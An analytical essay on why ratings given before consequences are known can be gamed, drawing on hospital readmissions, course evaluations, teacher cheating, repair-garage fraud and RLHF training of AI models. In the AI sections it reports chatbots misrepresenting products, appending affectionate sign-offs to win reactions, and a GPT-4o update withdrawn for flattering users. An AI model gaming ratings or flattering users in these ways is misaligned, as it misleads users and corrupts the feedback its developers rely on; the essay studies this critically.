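# Immediate ratings and late consequences in human professions and AI training

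## What an immediate rating records and what comes later

Hospitals, universities, shops and AI companies routinely ask people to rate what they have just received. The rating usually comes before the consequences. A student rates a course before sitting the exam for the next one, and a person rates a chatbot's advice before following it. Organisations still use these ratings to set pay and attract customers, and AI companies also use them to train the systems that gave the answers.

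Suppose a patient goes home after treatment for pneumonia, rates the hospital 9 out of 10, and is readmitted twelve days later. Or suppose a shopper asks a chatbot for a television with 8K resolution, gives its recommendation a thumbs-up, and buys the set, which turns out to be 4K. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *RLHS*. In a simulated shop, a chatbot they had trained on immediate ratings claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. The patient and the shopper both gave honest ratings of what they had experienced, which was attentive nursing for the patient and a clear, confident answer for the shopper.

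### Ratings, late signals and gaming

An immediate rating is a person's judgement of a service or an answer, made during or just after the encounter, before they know its consequences. A late signal is evidence about the quality of the encounter that arrives afterwards, such as a readmission, a later exam result, a malpractice claim or a customer who does not return. Metric gaming means raising a score in ways that do not improve, or that harm, what the score is supposed to measure.

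American hospitals produce both ratings and evidence of later consequences for the same patients. According to *HCAHPS*, a description of the national patient survey by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the country's main public health insurance programmes, hospitals question a random sample of adult patients between 48 hours and six weeks after discharge. Patients rate the hospital from 0 (worst possible) to 10 (best possible), in a question reproduced in NRC Health's *Updated HCAHPS Survey Dimensions* (2024). CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* counts unplanned returns to the same or another acute-care hospital within 30 days of the first discharge, whatever the main diagnosis at readmission. The measure covers six conditions and procedures, including pneumonia, heart failure and hip or knee replacement. Survey scores have counted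 towards hospitals' incentive payments since October 2012, and high readmission rates reduce what a hospital receives.

The two windows overlap, so a patient who returned to hospital on the twelfth day might fill in the supposedly immediate survey on the twentieth. On the form, CMS (2024) instructs patients, "Do not include any other hospital stays in your answers." The patient should therefore score the first stay as if the second had not happened, but the completed form doesn't show how well the patient managed this. Immediate and later ratings differ more in what the rater knows than in the number of days that have passed. A rating that someone gives after seeing a real or simulated outcome is a hindsight rating.

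Raising a score is often legitimate. A hospital that cleans its rooms more often will probably get a better cleanliness score, and the rooms will be cleaner. But a doctor who prescribes a useless antibiotic because the patient expects one has gamed the rating. Gaming can also happen without anyone intending it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained models at Meta partly on the predicted chance that a user would add a heart to a message. When they gave that goal too much weight, a model began to end its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This happened because training makes high-scoring text more likely, and affectionate goodbyes scored well.

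### Where each judgement falls in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it within post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Another stage uses problems whose answers a program can check immediately, such as mathematics. RLHF is used for style and preferences that nobody knows how to write as a formula.

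The method became widely known through InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built at OpenAI and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the system to imitate. The next stage collected feedback through comparisons. In the simplest form, a person sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Ouyang and colleagues saved time by showing between four and nine answers and asking for a ranking, which breaks down into pairs, so four answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. The person judges the answers after reading them but before anyone has acted on them. The winner need not be correct because, as Lambert notes, it only has to be better than the alternatives on the screen.

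The researchers then fit a reward model, which is a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B has r(B), the reward model's prediction is:

Probability that the rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

An answer has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen over another with the same score, about 73% if it leads by one point, and about 88% if it leads by two. Fitting adjusts the scores until these predictions match the contractors' choices as closely as possible. The reward model then extends those choices to answers the contractors never read, without any new human judgement.

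In the last step, the assistant writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and training makes answers with high scores more likely. A penalty stops the assistant from drifting too far from the version that imitated the contractors. In Ouyang and colleagues' set-up, each episode is one prompt and one response, and it ends once the response is scored. So nothing that happens after the contractor's ranking enters the calculation, and an answer's score would not change if a customer lost money on it a month later.

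Early in the project, Ouyang and colleagues tried to assess consequences by having contractors mark answers as "potentially harmful". They stopped because this "required too much speculation about how the outputs would ultimately be used". Instead, they asked narrower questions about what a reader can see in the text, such as whether an answer contains violent content or denigrates a protected group. That was a reasonable change for a labelling task. More careful raters would not have helped much, because information about how the answers would be used did not yet exist.

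### What a contractor and a user can know

A contractor judges an answer to somebody else's question. Ouyang and colleagues asked theirs to infer what the person who wrote the prompt wanted, and acknowledged that this inference could be wrong. The contractors ranked answers that the researchers had generated for the purpose, which the customer who wrote the prompt may never have seen, so many of those answers had no later outcome to look up. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which is evidence that they read the answers in similar ways, but not that the advice would have worked. Many teams now have an AI model make the comparisons, which has the same limitation because the model judges the same text at the same moment.

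A user who clicks a thumbs-up is in a different position, because the user knows why the question came up, will live with the result, and is the person most likely to see it. But the click nearly always comes before that result. At Meta, for example, Han and colleagues found heart reactions on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, often as a friendly way to end a conversation, when the user has typically just read the advice. A thumbs-down can be a little more informative, because some answers fail immediately. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the same account concerns an April 2025 update to the GPT-4o model that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users after adding thumbs data to the training rewards.

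Some products combine the two arrangements by showing the user two answers and recording which one the user clicks. *Users as Annotators* (2025) focuses on the lack of quality control in such data and proposes a statistical method to estimate how attentive each user was. Attentive users' choices are more useful than careless ones, but even attentive users know why they are being asked and choose without knowing how either answer would turn out.

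Contractors and users are therefore both forecasting. Liang and colleagues model an immediate rating as the value a person expects, given their beliefs at the end of the conversation, which has just shaped those beliefs. An assistant can then get a higher rating either by giving advice that leads to a better outcome or by making the rater more optimistic about the same outcome. The reward model cannot distinguish between the two. Delay matters especially for gaming because training can exploit a rater whose forecast depends on the answer, whereas a rater who was merely ignorant would only add noise.

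The argument is weaker where success is visible at once. In the position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) accept that immediate preferences work well for judging whether an answer followed instructions or explained something clearly. They are concerned about relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where they write that platforms rarely observe whether a conversation later helped with the problem that prompted it.

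### Five conditions for a late signal to restrain gaming

A late signal can exist without restraining anyone's behavior. The checklist below comes from no single source. It combines the economics of reputation with credit assignment. In the economics of reputation, a seller behaves well today because buyers who discover bad work will take their business elsewhere. Credit assignment is the machine-learning problem of working out which earlier action produced a later reward.

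1. The client finds out. A patient knows about a readmission. A driver who pays for a repair that the car did not need leaves with a working car and may never know. Economists call such a service a credence good, meaning that its buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was the one needed. Someone else can sometimes find out on the client's behalf, as CMS does when it counts readmissions.

2. Someone can trace the outcome to the act. Tracing a later outcome to the particular act or answer that caused it is called attribution. A person who takes a chatbot's advice about changing jobs may also ask a friend, and the result depends on the new employer as well. In training the difficulty grows with time. Anderson and colleagues argue that feedback becomes sparse and noisy over longer horizons, so that optimisation moves towards whatever signal is plentiful.

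3. The outcome costs the person responsible. The readmission penalty falls on the hospital, not directly on the doctor who sent the patient home, and it is usually small. Becker's Hospital Review, in *CMS: More hospitals to face higher readmission penalties in 2026*, puts 70.1% of hospitals below a 1% penalty for fiscal 2026. An AI model has no income to lose. The nearest equivalent is a lower reward during training, and that requires the company to record the outcome and feed it back.

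4. The signal arrives while behaviour can still change. The fiscal 2026 penalties rest on discharges between July 2021 and June 2024. Since that fiscal year began in October 2025, the money follows the discharge by anything from 15 months to more than four years. AI products move faster than this. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year in ChatGPT, so an outcome that took a year to appear would have concerned a model that the company had since altered several times. One response is to use a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts an outcome too slow to wait for. The surrogate then has to predict well, including after people start to optimise it.

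5. The signal measures what matters. Retention, the share of users who come back to a product within a set period, is late and easy to count. But people return out of habit, and a person whose problem has gone away may have no reason to return. Anderson and colleagues object that retention targets reward continued interaction even where less of it would be better for the user.

A simplified calculation shows how the first four conditions interact. Suppose an expert gains G by gaming one encounter and risks losing future business worth L. Let F be the chance that the client finds out, A the chance that the client then blames the right act, and D a discount for delay, between 0 and 1. The late signal makes gaming unprofitable only if:

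G < F × A × D × L

In an invented example, gaming a rating brings a gain of 100 and risks a loss of 1,000, with a 50% chance of discovery, a 50% chance of correct blame, and a discount factor of 0.8. The expected loss is 200, which exceeds the gain, so gaming is not worthwhile. If only one client in five ever finds out, the expected loss drops to 80 and gaming becomes worthwhile, although the penalty is just as severe. Many professionals also hold back because of conscience or training, and the formula covers only what the late signal adds to those.

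The formula describes how strongly a signal pushes behaviour, not in which direction, so it leaves out whether the signal measures what matters. A visible, traceable, consequential and prompt signal that tracks the wrong thing will strongly push behaviour the wrong way.

The table applies the checklist to four late signals and, for comparison, to AI ratings. Follow-on exams are those in a later course that builds on an earlier one. The delays for exams, claims and customers are approximate, and the last column is a judgement about which condition is weakest in each case.

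| Signal | Typical delay | Condition most in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-on exams | A term to a year or more | Cost to the person responsible: the results appear in a later course, often under another teacher |
| Readmissions | Up to 30 days for the return; about one to four years for the payment cut | Tracing the outcome to the act: the illness itself or conditions at home can also bring a patient back |
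| Malpractice claims | Usually years | Measuring what matters: a claim reflects a patient's decision to sue as well as any error by the doctor |
| Returning customers | Days to years, depending on how often people need the service | The client finding out: a customer who bought an unnecessary service may return satisfied |
| AI ratings | Usually seconds or minutes after reading | The client finding out: the rater has seldom acted on the answer yet, and a contractor never will |

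## Testing ratings against later results: follow-on courses

A university can check its course ratings against how each professor's students did in the next course. This comparison is usually misleading because students choose their professors. If ambitious students seek out a demanding professor, they will probably do well the following year whoever taught them, and the professor will get the credit. Students who struggle may also drop the subject, leaving no later result to compare.

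Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided both problems by studying the US Air Force Academy, a military university of about 4,500 students in Colorado. The Academy assigns students to professors at random and requires everyone to take the follow-on courses.

### Random assignment, common exams and compulsory sequels

The data cover 10,534 students who attended between autumn 2000 and spring 2007, and the 421 faculty members who taught them in 2,820 classes of about 20 students. The published results are for introductory calculus and the courses that build on it.

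A student's first mathematics course depends on placement tests. The registrar's algorithm then spreads women evenly across the classes in that course, then recruited male athletes, then everyone else. Within each group, it assigns students to professors at random. To check this, Carrell and West drew 10,000 artificial classes from the same intake for every real one and compared the students' academic records. They ran 80 tests for non-random placement with each of two methods, and got one positive result with the first and three with the second. Chance alone would produce about four in 80.

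All calculus professors followed one syllabus and gave the same exam at the same time. They divided the marking by question, so one professor marked question 1 for every student in the course and another marked question 2. Individual professors set no calculus quizzes or assignments in these years. Generous markers therefore had very little power to raise their own students' grades. But every professor saw the exam in advance and could choose how much class time to spend preparing for it.

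The students, including those who planned to major in the humanities, then took required courses such as Calculus II, physics and aeronautics. The registrar again assigned them at random, so no calculus professor's former students ended up with unusually good teachers in these courses.

This allowed Carrell and West to estimate two effects for each calculus professor, one on calculus marks and one on marks in the follow-on courses. Both are "value-added" estimates, meaning the part of students' results that goes with the teacher after allowing for the students' own backgrounds. The model treats a mark roughly as a sum:

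Mark = student's background + term + professor's effect + class effect + everything else

The class effect accounts for anything peculiar to one group, such as a disruptive student, so the professor effect includes only what recurs across a professor's classes. For follow-on marks, the model also adds an effect for the professor who taught the later course.

Carrell and West also tested whether Calculus II professors appeared to affect the marks their students had already earned in Calculus I. Since a professor cannot change an earlier mark, an apparent effect would mean that stronger students were ending up with particular professors. They found practically none. The check matters because, as they note, when Rothstein applied the same kind of model to ordinary school data, fifth-grade teachers appeared to have a large effect on fourth-grade scores.

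### Two invented teachers

Suppose two calculus professors each teach 100 randomly assigned students. All the figures here are invented.

| Invented result | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| Average student rating, out of 6 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Average calculus mark, out of 100 | 80 | 76 |
| Average mark in the follow-on course, out of 100 | 70 | 73 |

A department would promote A if it judged by ratings or the calculus exam, but B if it waited a year for the follow-on marks. If student marks in both courses have a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 10 points, A's students are 0.4 standard deviations ahead in calculus and 0.3 behind in the follow-on course. The 95% confidence interval for the three-point follow-on gap runs from about 0.2 to 5.8 points, so even a difference this large is barely distinguishable from chance.

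Real differences between professors are much smaller, typically about 0.05 standard deviations at the Academy, or half a point on the invented scale. A department would need about 3,200 students per professor, or 160 classes of 20, to distinguish two professors half a point apart with the same confidence. The professors in Carrell and West's data taught fewer than seven classes each on average. Their method is therefore of little use for judging any one professor, but pooling many professors can show whether the effects are correlated.

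### How calculus marks, later marks and ratings compared

Calculus professors affected students' marks in follow-on courses about as much as their marks in calculus. A professor one standard deviation better than average at raising calculus marks raised them by about 0.05 of a student standard deviation. The effect on follow-on marks of a professor one standard deviation better than average at raising those was also 0.05.

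Whether the same professors did well on both is much less certain. The estimated covariance, which is positive when two quantities rise together and negative when one falls as the other rises, was −0.0004, with a 95% interval from −0.0051 to 0.0043. Dividing by the variance of the calculus effect gives the share of a professor's calculus gain that carries over:

−0.0004 / 0.0028 = −0.14

Carrell and West's estimate is too uncertain to show whether professors who raise calculus marks tend to raise or lower later marks. Their point estimate implies that a professor who raises calculus marks by one point lowers later marks by 0.14 of a point. Given their estimates of how much the two effects vary, the covariance must lie between −0.0026 and 0.0026. Their confidence interval covers that whole range, which corresponds to every correlation from −1 to +1. They also ranked the professors on each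 effect and report a correlation of −0.68 between the rankings, but this is much weaker evidence than it appears because the rankings ignore the uncertainty about each professor's position.

The results for teaching experience are somewhat better evidence of a trade-off. Professors with more than three years of teaching at the Academy had a calculus effect 0.79 professor standard deviations lower than less experienced professors, and a follow-on effect 0.66 higher (standard error 0.29 for each). Carrell and West suggest that newer professors may stick to the exam material while experienced ones cover a wider range.

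On all six student evaluation questions that Carrell and West report, professors with better ratings had higher calculus effects and lower follow-on effects. The calculus results were all significant at the 5% level, while three of the follow-on results were significant at 5% and three only at 10%. In a typical result, one extra point on "Amount you learned in the course" was associated with a calculus effect 0.59 professor standard deviations higher (standard error 0.23) and a follow-on effect 0.47 lower (standard error 0.24). The six questions come from the same form and their answers probably move together, so they are much weaker evidence than six independent results would be. The calculus professor with the worst follow-on effect ranked sixth in the student evaluations.

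Carrell and West drew a milder conclusion in their 2008 working paper, where they called evaluations "poor predictors of follow-on course achievement". In the published abstract, they concluded that highly effective first-course professors teach in ways that raise their evaluations but harm later results. The analysis also changed. In 2008 they used 12,568 students across calculus, science and humanities, and compared each student's marks with the ratings the professor received from other classes that term, so that an incident in one class could not affect both. Of the 27 follow-on estimates, 14 were positive, 13 were negative, and none was significant at 5%. For calculus alone, an extra point on "amount you learned" was associated with follow-on marks 0.014 standard deviations higher, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In 2010 they compared career-average ratings with the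 estimated professor effects, for calculus only.

Retellings of the study sometimes merge its two versions. Devlin's *Student Teaching Evaluations are Effective, but Not in the Way You Think* says that higher ratings go with worse learning, but describes the 2008 sample and repeats its "very poor predictors" finding. A poor predictor is different from one that reliably points in the wrong direction. Both versions support the claim that good ratings were no sign of better results later. For the Academy, only the 2010 analysis supports the claim that good ratings predicted worse results.

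### Is a military academy too unusual?

Air Force cadets pay no tuition, cannot choose their professors for required courses and owe the service five years as officers, so they may well study differently from other students. Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, ran a similar test at Bocconi, a private university in Milan whose graduates mostly enter the ordinary job market.

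Braga and colleagues followed the students who entered in 1998/99, the only year for which the records show that students were randomly reassigned to classes for every compulsory course. Teachers of the same course shared a syllabus, and students on the same degree programme sat the same exam. For each of 230 classes, the researchers calculated how its students did in their other compulsory courses, then adjusted for class size, the mix of students, the time of the lecture and the teacher's observable characteristics. They treated what remained as the teacher's effectiveness. The other courses included some taken in the same term, so the measure doesn't reflect only later results.

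The best and worst teachers of a course differed in their effect on students' later performance by 0.23 of a student standard deviation on average. Braga and colleagues had put the gap at 0.43 in an earlier version of the paper, so its size depends on the method of calculation. A teacher one standard deviation more effective received ratings for overall teaching quality about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move a teacher from the middle of the ratings to the 31st percentile. Teachers whose students did well in the teacher's own exam got better ratings. The negative relation between ratings and later performance remained in the version that Braga and colleagues published in 2014.

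The Bocconi results make it harder to dismiss the Academy's results as peculiar to a military school. But Bocconi is also a selective university with a largely fixed curriculum, and the design requires something like a fixed curriculum, because students who choose their courses freely won't necessarily all have comparable later results. The subject also matters. In their working paper, Carrell and West found that humanities professors had only small and statistically insignificant effects on the next course, perhaps because an essay class depends less on the one before it than aeronautics depends on calculus.

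In *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom*, Insler, McQuoid and colleagues (2021) later studied courses in a wide range of subjects, with students randomly assigned to instructors. They found that instructors who raised scores on the common final exam also raised performance in the follow-on course. The Air Force estimate of this relation was negative, but its interval was so wide that the two results hardly conflict.

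Education Next's *First-of-its-kind study measures college instructor quality* reports another positive link, between instructors' effects on scores in an introductory college mathematics course and in its sequel. In online classes, an effective instructor raised scores by 0.14 standard deviations in the first course and 0.05 in the second. Student evaluations did not distinguish effective from ineffective instructors. A good exam can therefore be a reasonable surrogate for later learning in some settings. The evidence for student ratings is worse, since the studies that compared them with teachers' later effects found either no useful relation or a negative one.

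### Lenient grading or different teaching?

Students may just be rewarding professors who grade easily. Weinberg, Fleisher and Hashimoto (2007), in *Evaluating Methods for Evaluating Instruction*, had already used grades in subsequent courses as a measure of learning and found that evaluations rise with current grades. But Braga and colleagues point out that the students in that study chose their own courses. Ordinary grades also depend on both what a student learned and how generously the professor marked.

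At the Air Force Academy, joint marking removes most of that ambiguity. If one calculus professor's students score higher there, it is very probably because of something that happened in the classroom. At Bocconi, teachers marked their own students' papers, and a coordinator checked for large discrepancies. Students filled in the evaluations before the exam, so they could reward a teacher only for the grade they expected.

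In *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom*, Insler and colleagues could separate instructors' effect on exam scores from their leniency in grading, because they had both a common exam marked by a committee and a grade awarded by the instructor. Instructors who gave easier subjective grades considerably harmed their students' later performance, while those who raised common exam scores helped it. Leniency is therefore a problem in its own right, but it can't explain the calculus results.

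Braga and colleagues offer an explanation based on effort. In their model, a teacher divides the course between real teaching, which pays off only if students work, and drilling for the exam, which gives everyone about the same grade for no effort. Let m be the share of real teaching, h(e) the grade that a student earns from it with effort e, and x the grade from drilling. The student's satisfaction is:

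m × h(e) + (1 − m) × x − e² / (2a)

The last term is the burden of effort, which is lower for students with greater ability a. Each student chooses the effort that suits them best. A small increase in real teaching then changes satisfaction at the rate h(e) − x. More real teaching makes a strong student happier if h(e) exceeds x, meaning that the student gains more by working than drilling would have given. It makes a weaker student less happy, even if the course would have helped later. If students rate their own satisfaction, a class with many weaker students will give a good teacher lower ratings.

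Two of the findings fit this account. Ratings agreed better with later effectiveness in classes with more high-ability students, and students gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days. The weather probably changed how students felt when they filled in the questionnaire, but it cannot have changed the quality of a whole term's teaching.

The unpopular teachers may only look effective, because students who get a poor mark from a bad teacher may work harder the next year to make up for it. Carrell and West acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Braga and colleagues tested it by adjusting for students' average grades in all previous courses, and their estimates of teacher effectiveness barely changed.

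The differences are also small. A one-point better rating at the Academy corresponds to follow-on marks about 0.02 of a student standard deviation lower. But small effects can accumulate. Braga and colleagues compared hypothetical students who had teachers from the top 5% in every compulsory course with others who always had teachers from the bottom 5%. The two groups' average grades differed by more than 7%, which the researchers translate into roughly 300 to 400 euros a year in starting pay. And a university that promotes people on ratings needs those ratings to have a clearly positive relation with learning, so even a zero or slightly negative relation is a problem.

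### Gains that vanish the next year

Later results can also help to catch a teacher who has cheated. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools who had altered pupils' answers on standardised tests or otherwise helped them cheat. This is test-score gaming, which doesn't depend on anyone's approval, including the pupils'.

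Jacob and Levitt combined two kinds of evidence. The first was odd patterns in the answer sheets. If a teacher corrects pupils' answers to the same run of questions on many sheets, those sheets will share an improbable block of identical answers. Some pupils may also get hard questions right but miss easy ones that others with the same total score usually get right.

The second was a large gain in one year followed by an unusually poor one. A pupil who has really learned fractions should still know some of them next spring, whereas an altered answer sheet leaves nothing behind. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class by its test gain in the current year and by the gain of the same pupils in the following year, with both ranks running from 0 to 1, and calculated:

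Fluctuation score = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Teacher C's class ranks at 0.98 this year and its pupils rank at 0.03 the next. The score is 0.96 + 0.94 = 1.90, close to the maximum of 2. Teacher D's class also ranks at 0.98, so this year's results alone don't distinguish the two teachers. But D's pupils make an average gain the next year and rank at 0.50, which gives D a score of 0.96 + 0.25 = 1.21.

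A high fluctuation score does not prove cheating, because honest gains also fade. Carrell and West cite work by Jacob, Lefgren and Sims in which only about 20% of a schoolteacher's effect on test scores survived into the next year. A class can also have a lucky day followed by an ordinary one. So Jacob and Levitt looked for classes that were extreme on both kinds of evidence. Few honest classes should be, so they used the number of classes above what they would expect without cheating to estimate how common it was. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms a year.

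The Chicago school system later tested the method directly, as Jacob and Levitt describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2003), by retesting selected classes under tighter control a few weeks after the original exam. Scores fell sharply in the classes that the method had marked as suspicious, but classes with large gains and normal answer patterns mostly kept their gains. A retest within weeks provides a check on the original scores much sooner than the next year's exam, and it leaves students less time to forget what they had actually learned.

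### Did anyone's career depend on the later results?

The studies discussed so far test whether an early measure agrees with a later one. They offer little evidence that the later measure restrained anybody. Carrell and West describe no bonus, penalty or promotion at the Air Force Academy that depended on how a professor's students did in later courses. They built the measure themselves from the Academy's records. Under the five conditions set out earlier, the outcome existed and researchers could trace it, but it seems to have had no consequences for the professor.

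Carrell and West note that many American universities use student evaluations in decisions on promotion and tenure, and that some school systems tie teachers' bonuses and dismissals to test scores. A professor who wanted promotion would have had reason to care about student evaluations. Students completed these before they could discover in a later engineering course that their calculus course had taught them too little.

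When only the early score counts, teachers may cheat to raise it, as some did in Chicago. Jacob and Levitt found that this cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. The next year's scores were always available for comparison, but they affected individual teachers only after the school system began to investigate, retest and discipline people.

Paying professors according to their students' results in follow-on courses would probably treat individual professors unfairly, judging by the Academy's data. With seven classes of 20, chance differences between students alone would shift a professor's average in any one later course by about 0.08 standard deviations, while the real differences between professors are about 0.05. Most of the bonus money would therefore go to professors who happened to get stronger students. Carrell and West point instead to a proposal by Barlevy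 and Neal, who would pay teachers by how their students rank against comparable students and write entirely new questions for every test. New questions make it pointless to coach students on old ones, though the test would still come at the end of the same course.

A different study would be needed to test whether being judged on later results restrains teachers. It would compare how professors taught before and after their university began basing promotions on students' marks in follow-on courses. Neither the Air Force Academy nor Bocconi made such a change during the years studied. Random assignment would also help in that study, as it would in studies of exams taken after AI tutoring.

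## Measuring how far returning customers and reputation restrain experts

Professors at the Air Force Academy lost nothing when their former students did badly in a later course, but a mechanic who does bad work can lose the customer and the profit on every later visit. Economists often propose the threat of losing business as a remedy for markets where buyers cannot judge quality before they pay. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, credit the idea to Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler (1981), among others.

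### What a returning customer is worth

Suppose a mechanic can make an extra g by cheating a customer once. Each honest visit earns a profit of v, and the mechanic values the profit from the next visit at d times the profit from this one, with d between 0 and 1. The discount d allows both for the wait and for the chance that the customer will move away in any case. All the future visits together are then worth:

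dv + d²v + d³v + … = dv / (1 − d)

Let p be the chance that the customer notices the cheating and leaves for good. Honest work pays when the gain from cheating is no larger than the future profit it puts at risk:

g ≤ p × dv / (1 − d)

With g = 100, v = 20 and d = 0.9, the future visits are worth 180, so p must be at least 100 / 180, or about 0.56, to deter cheating. If only one cheated customer in ten notices and leaves, the expected loss from cheating is 18, far less than the gain of 100.

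This is a more detailed version of the earlier inequality, G < F × A × D × L. The term p combines the chance that the customer finds out with the chance that they blame the right act, and dv / (1 − d) is the sum of the discounted losses from each visit.

A mechanic who cheats on every visit earns v + g each time and keeps the customer with probability 1 − p. Counting today's visit, the customer is worth (v + g) / (1 − d(1 − p)) to this mechanic and v / (1 − d) to an honest one. The honest mechanic earns more under exactly the condition above. In the example, with p at 0.1, the cheating mechanic makes about 632 from the customer and the honest mechanic makes 200.

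Detection alone doesn't deter an expert who has little future business to lose. If d falls to 0.8, future visits are worth only 80, and cheating is profitable even if every victim notices.

A known final visit causes a different problem. The mechanic has nothing to lose on that visit and will cheat. A customer who expects this has no reason to reward good behaviour on the visit before, so the mechanic may as well cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier visit, back to the first. Few people know which visit to their garage will be the last, but participants in laboratory experiments usually know when the experiment will end.

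### Which kinds of cheating a customer notices

Car repair is a typical credence good, a term that Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes three ways an expert can exploit the buyer's ignorance. The table applies them to a car with a leaking cooler, an example from *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020).

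| Type of cheating | What the mechanic does | What the customer can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment | Replaces a gasket when the car needs a new cooler | The leak comes back |
| Overtreatment | Replaces the cooler when a new gasket would have been enough | Nothing, because the car works |
| Overcharging | Fits a gasket and bills for a cooler | Nothing, unless somebody checks the part |

For the needless cooler, p is close to zero. The customer would probably give the garage a good rating and may well return. A customer may eventually suspect that a garage prescribes too much work, as Iowa State University's *The economics of the automotive repair trade* suggests, but only after many visits.

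Undertreatment is easier to notice, but it can be hard to attribute to the mechanic. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer point out that the symptoms of a badly repaired car may take a few weeks to return, and that the car might later break down for other reasons. A customer who leaves whenever something goes wrong will therefore sometimes punish a mechanic who did honest work.

### Undercover visits to garages

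Schneider (2012), in *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, measured the effect of repeat custom directly by sending undercover researchers to garages with a test car. In matched visits, the researchers posed either as one-time customers or as people likely to return. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, the likely regulars mentioned that they were new in town and looking for a reliable garage, while the others mentioned that they were leaving town.

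For a driver who is leaving, d is practically zero, so the garage has no later profit to protect. A newcomer might return, which should give mechanics a reason to treat newcomers better. Schneider found that the prospect of repeat business did not significantly improve the results. Overtreatment and undertreatment were widespread, and more than half of the repairs the garages carried out were unnecessary.

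The newcomers did pay about 37% less for the diagnosis. Schneider interpreted this as mechanics responding to the prospect of repeat business by lowering their fee rather than by improving the repair. This would be a sensible way to win customers who can compare fees but cannot judge a diagnosis.

The experiment can rule out only a large effect on repairs. Rasch and Waibel (2015) report 51 visits in *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?* If those visits were split evenly between the two stories, and about half of each group received bad treatment, the margin of error on the difference would be about 27 percentage points. The experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of 10 or 15 points. Some mechanics may also have doubted a stranger's promise to return.

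Rasch and Waibel found evidence in the other direction when they analysed garage tests by the ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club. The club prepared its members' cars with five faults, including a loose exhaust and a low coolant level, and sent them to garages near the members' homes. Rasch and Waibel counted a garage as overcharging if it billed for more repairs than it had performed, but did not count unnecessary repairs that it had carried out.

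Rasch and Waibel used distance to the nearest motorway to identify garages with little reputation to lose. The ADAC tows broken-down cars to the nearest garage for free, so a garage beside a motorway probably serves many drivers who will never return. After adjusting for local competition and for each garage's finances and competence, they estimated that garages within 1.5 kilometres of a motorway were 7.7 percentage points more likely to overcharge.

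Rasch and Waibel acknowledge that this estimate rests on very few cases. Only six of the 134 garages overcharged, three of the 38 close to a motorway (7.9%) and three of the other 96 (3.1%). If one of the three near a motorway had been a few kilometres further away, the rates would have been 5.4% and 4.1%. The unadjusted difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.23). When the researchers added 25 garages from a single chain, they had to drop the adjustment for finances, and the adjusted effect was no longer significant.

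The drivers in the ADAC tests were also local people bringing in a car for inspection, not stranded travellers. The data might therefore show that garages with more passing trade treat customers worse in general, but they cannot show that a mechanic treats a one-time customer worse than a regular. Schneider's design tests this directly, so I would give its null result more weight than the motorway finding, even with so few visits.

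### A laboratory market with and without reputation

In a laboratory, experimenters can control whether customers can recognise a seller. Dulleck and colleagues recruited 936 students to play customers and sellers, in groups of four customers and four sellers, for 16 rounds. In each round a customer had a minor or a major problem, with equal probability, and only the seller learned which. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and fixed only minor problems, while the expensive one cost 6 points and fixed both kinds. A solved problem was worth 10 points to the customer, and anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points.

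The researchers switched four features on and off, which gave 16 versions of the market:

- Under liability, the seller had to provide a treatment that solved the problem.
- Under verifiability, the seller could charge only for the treatment actually provided.
- Under competition, customers could choose among the four sellers.
- Under reputation, customers could recognise a seller and look back at their own earlier dealings, though not at anyone else's.

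The table compares three versions without verifiability or competition.

| Result | No safeguards | Reputation only | Liability only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who chose to trade | 45% | 63% | 82% |
| Undertreatment of major problems | 53% | 56% | Impossible by design |
| Overcharging after a cheap treatment | 88% | 62% | 75% |
| Share of the possible gains from trade achieved | 18% | 27% | 84% |

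Reputation significantly increased trade and reduced overcharging, but sellers were no more likely to help customers and still left more than half of the major problems unsolved. Customers earned an average of 0.75 points a round, less than half of what they would have received by staying out of the market. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the chance to build a reputation may even hurt customers by making them too trusting.

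Liability worked far better, partly because the experimenters removed the option to undertreat, which no court can do. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer note that a customer has to prove that the service failed, and that some failures are bad luck, which is a particular difficulty for malpractice liability in medicine.

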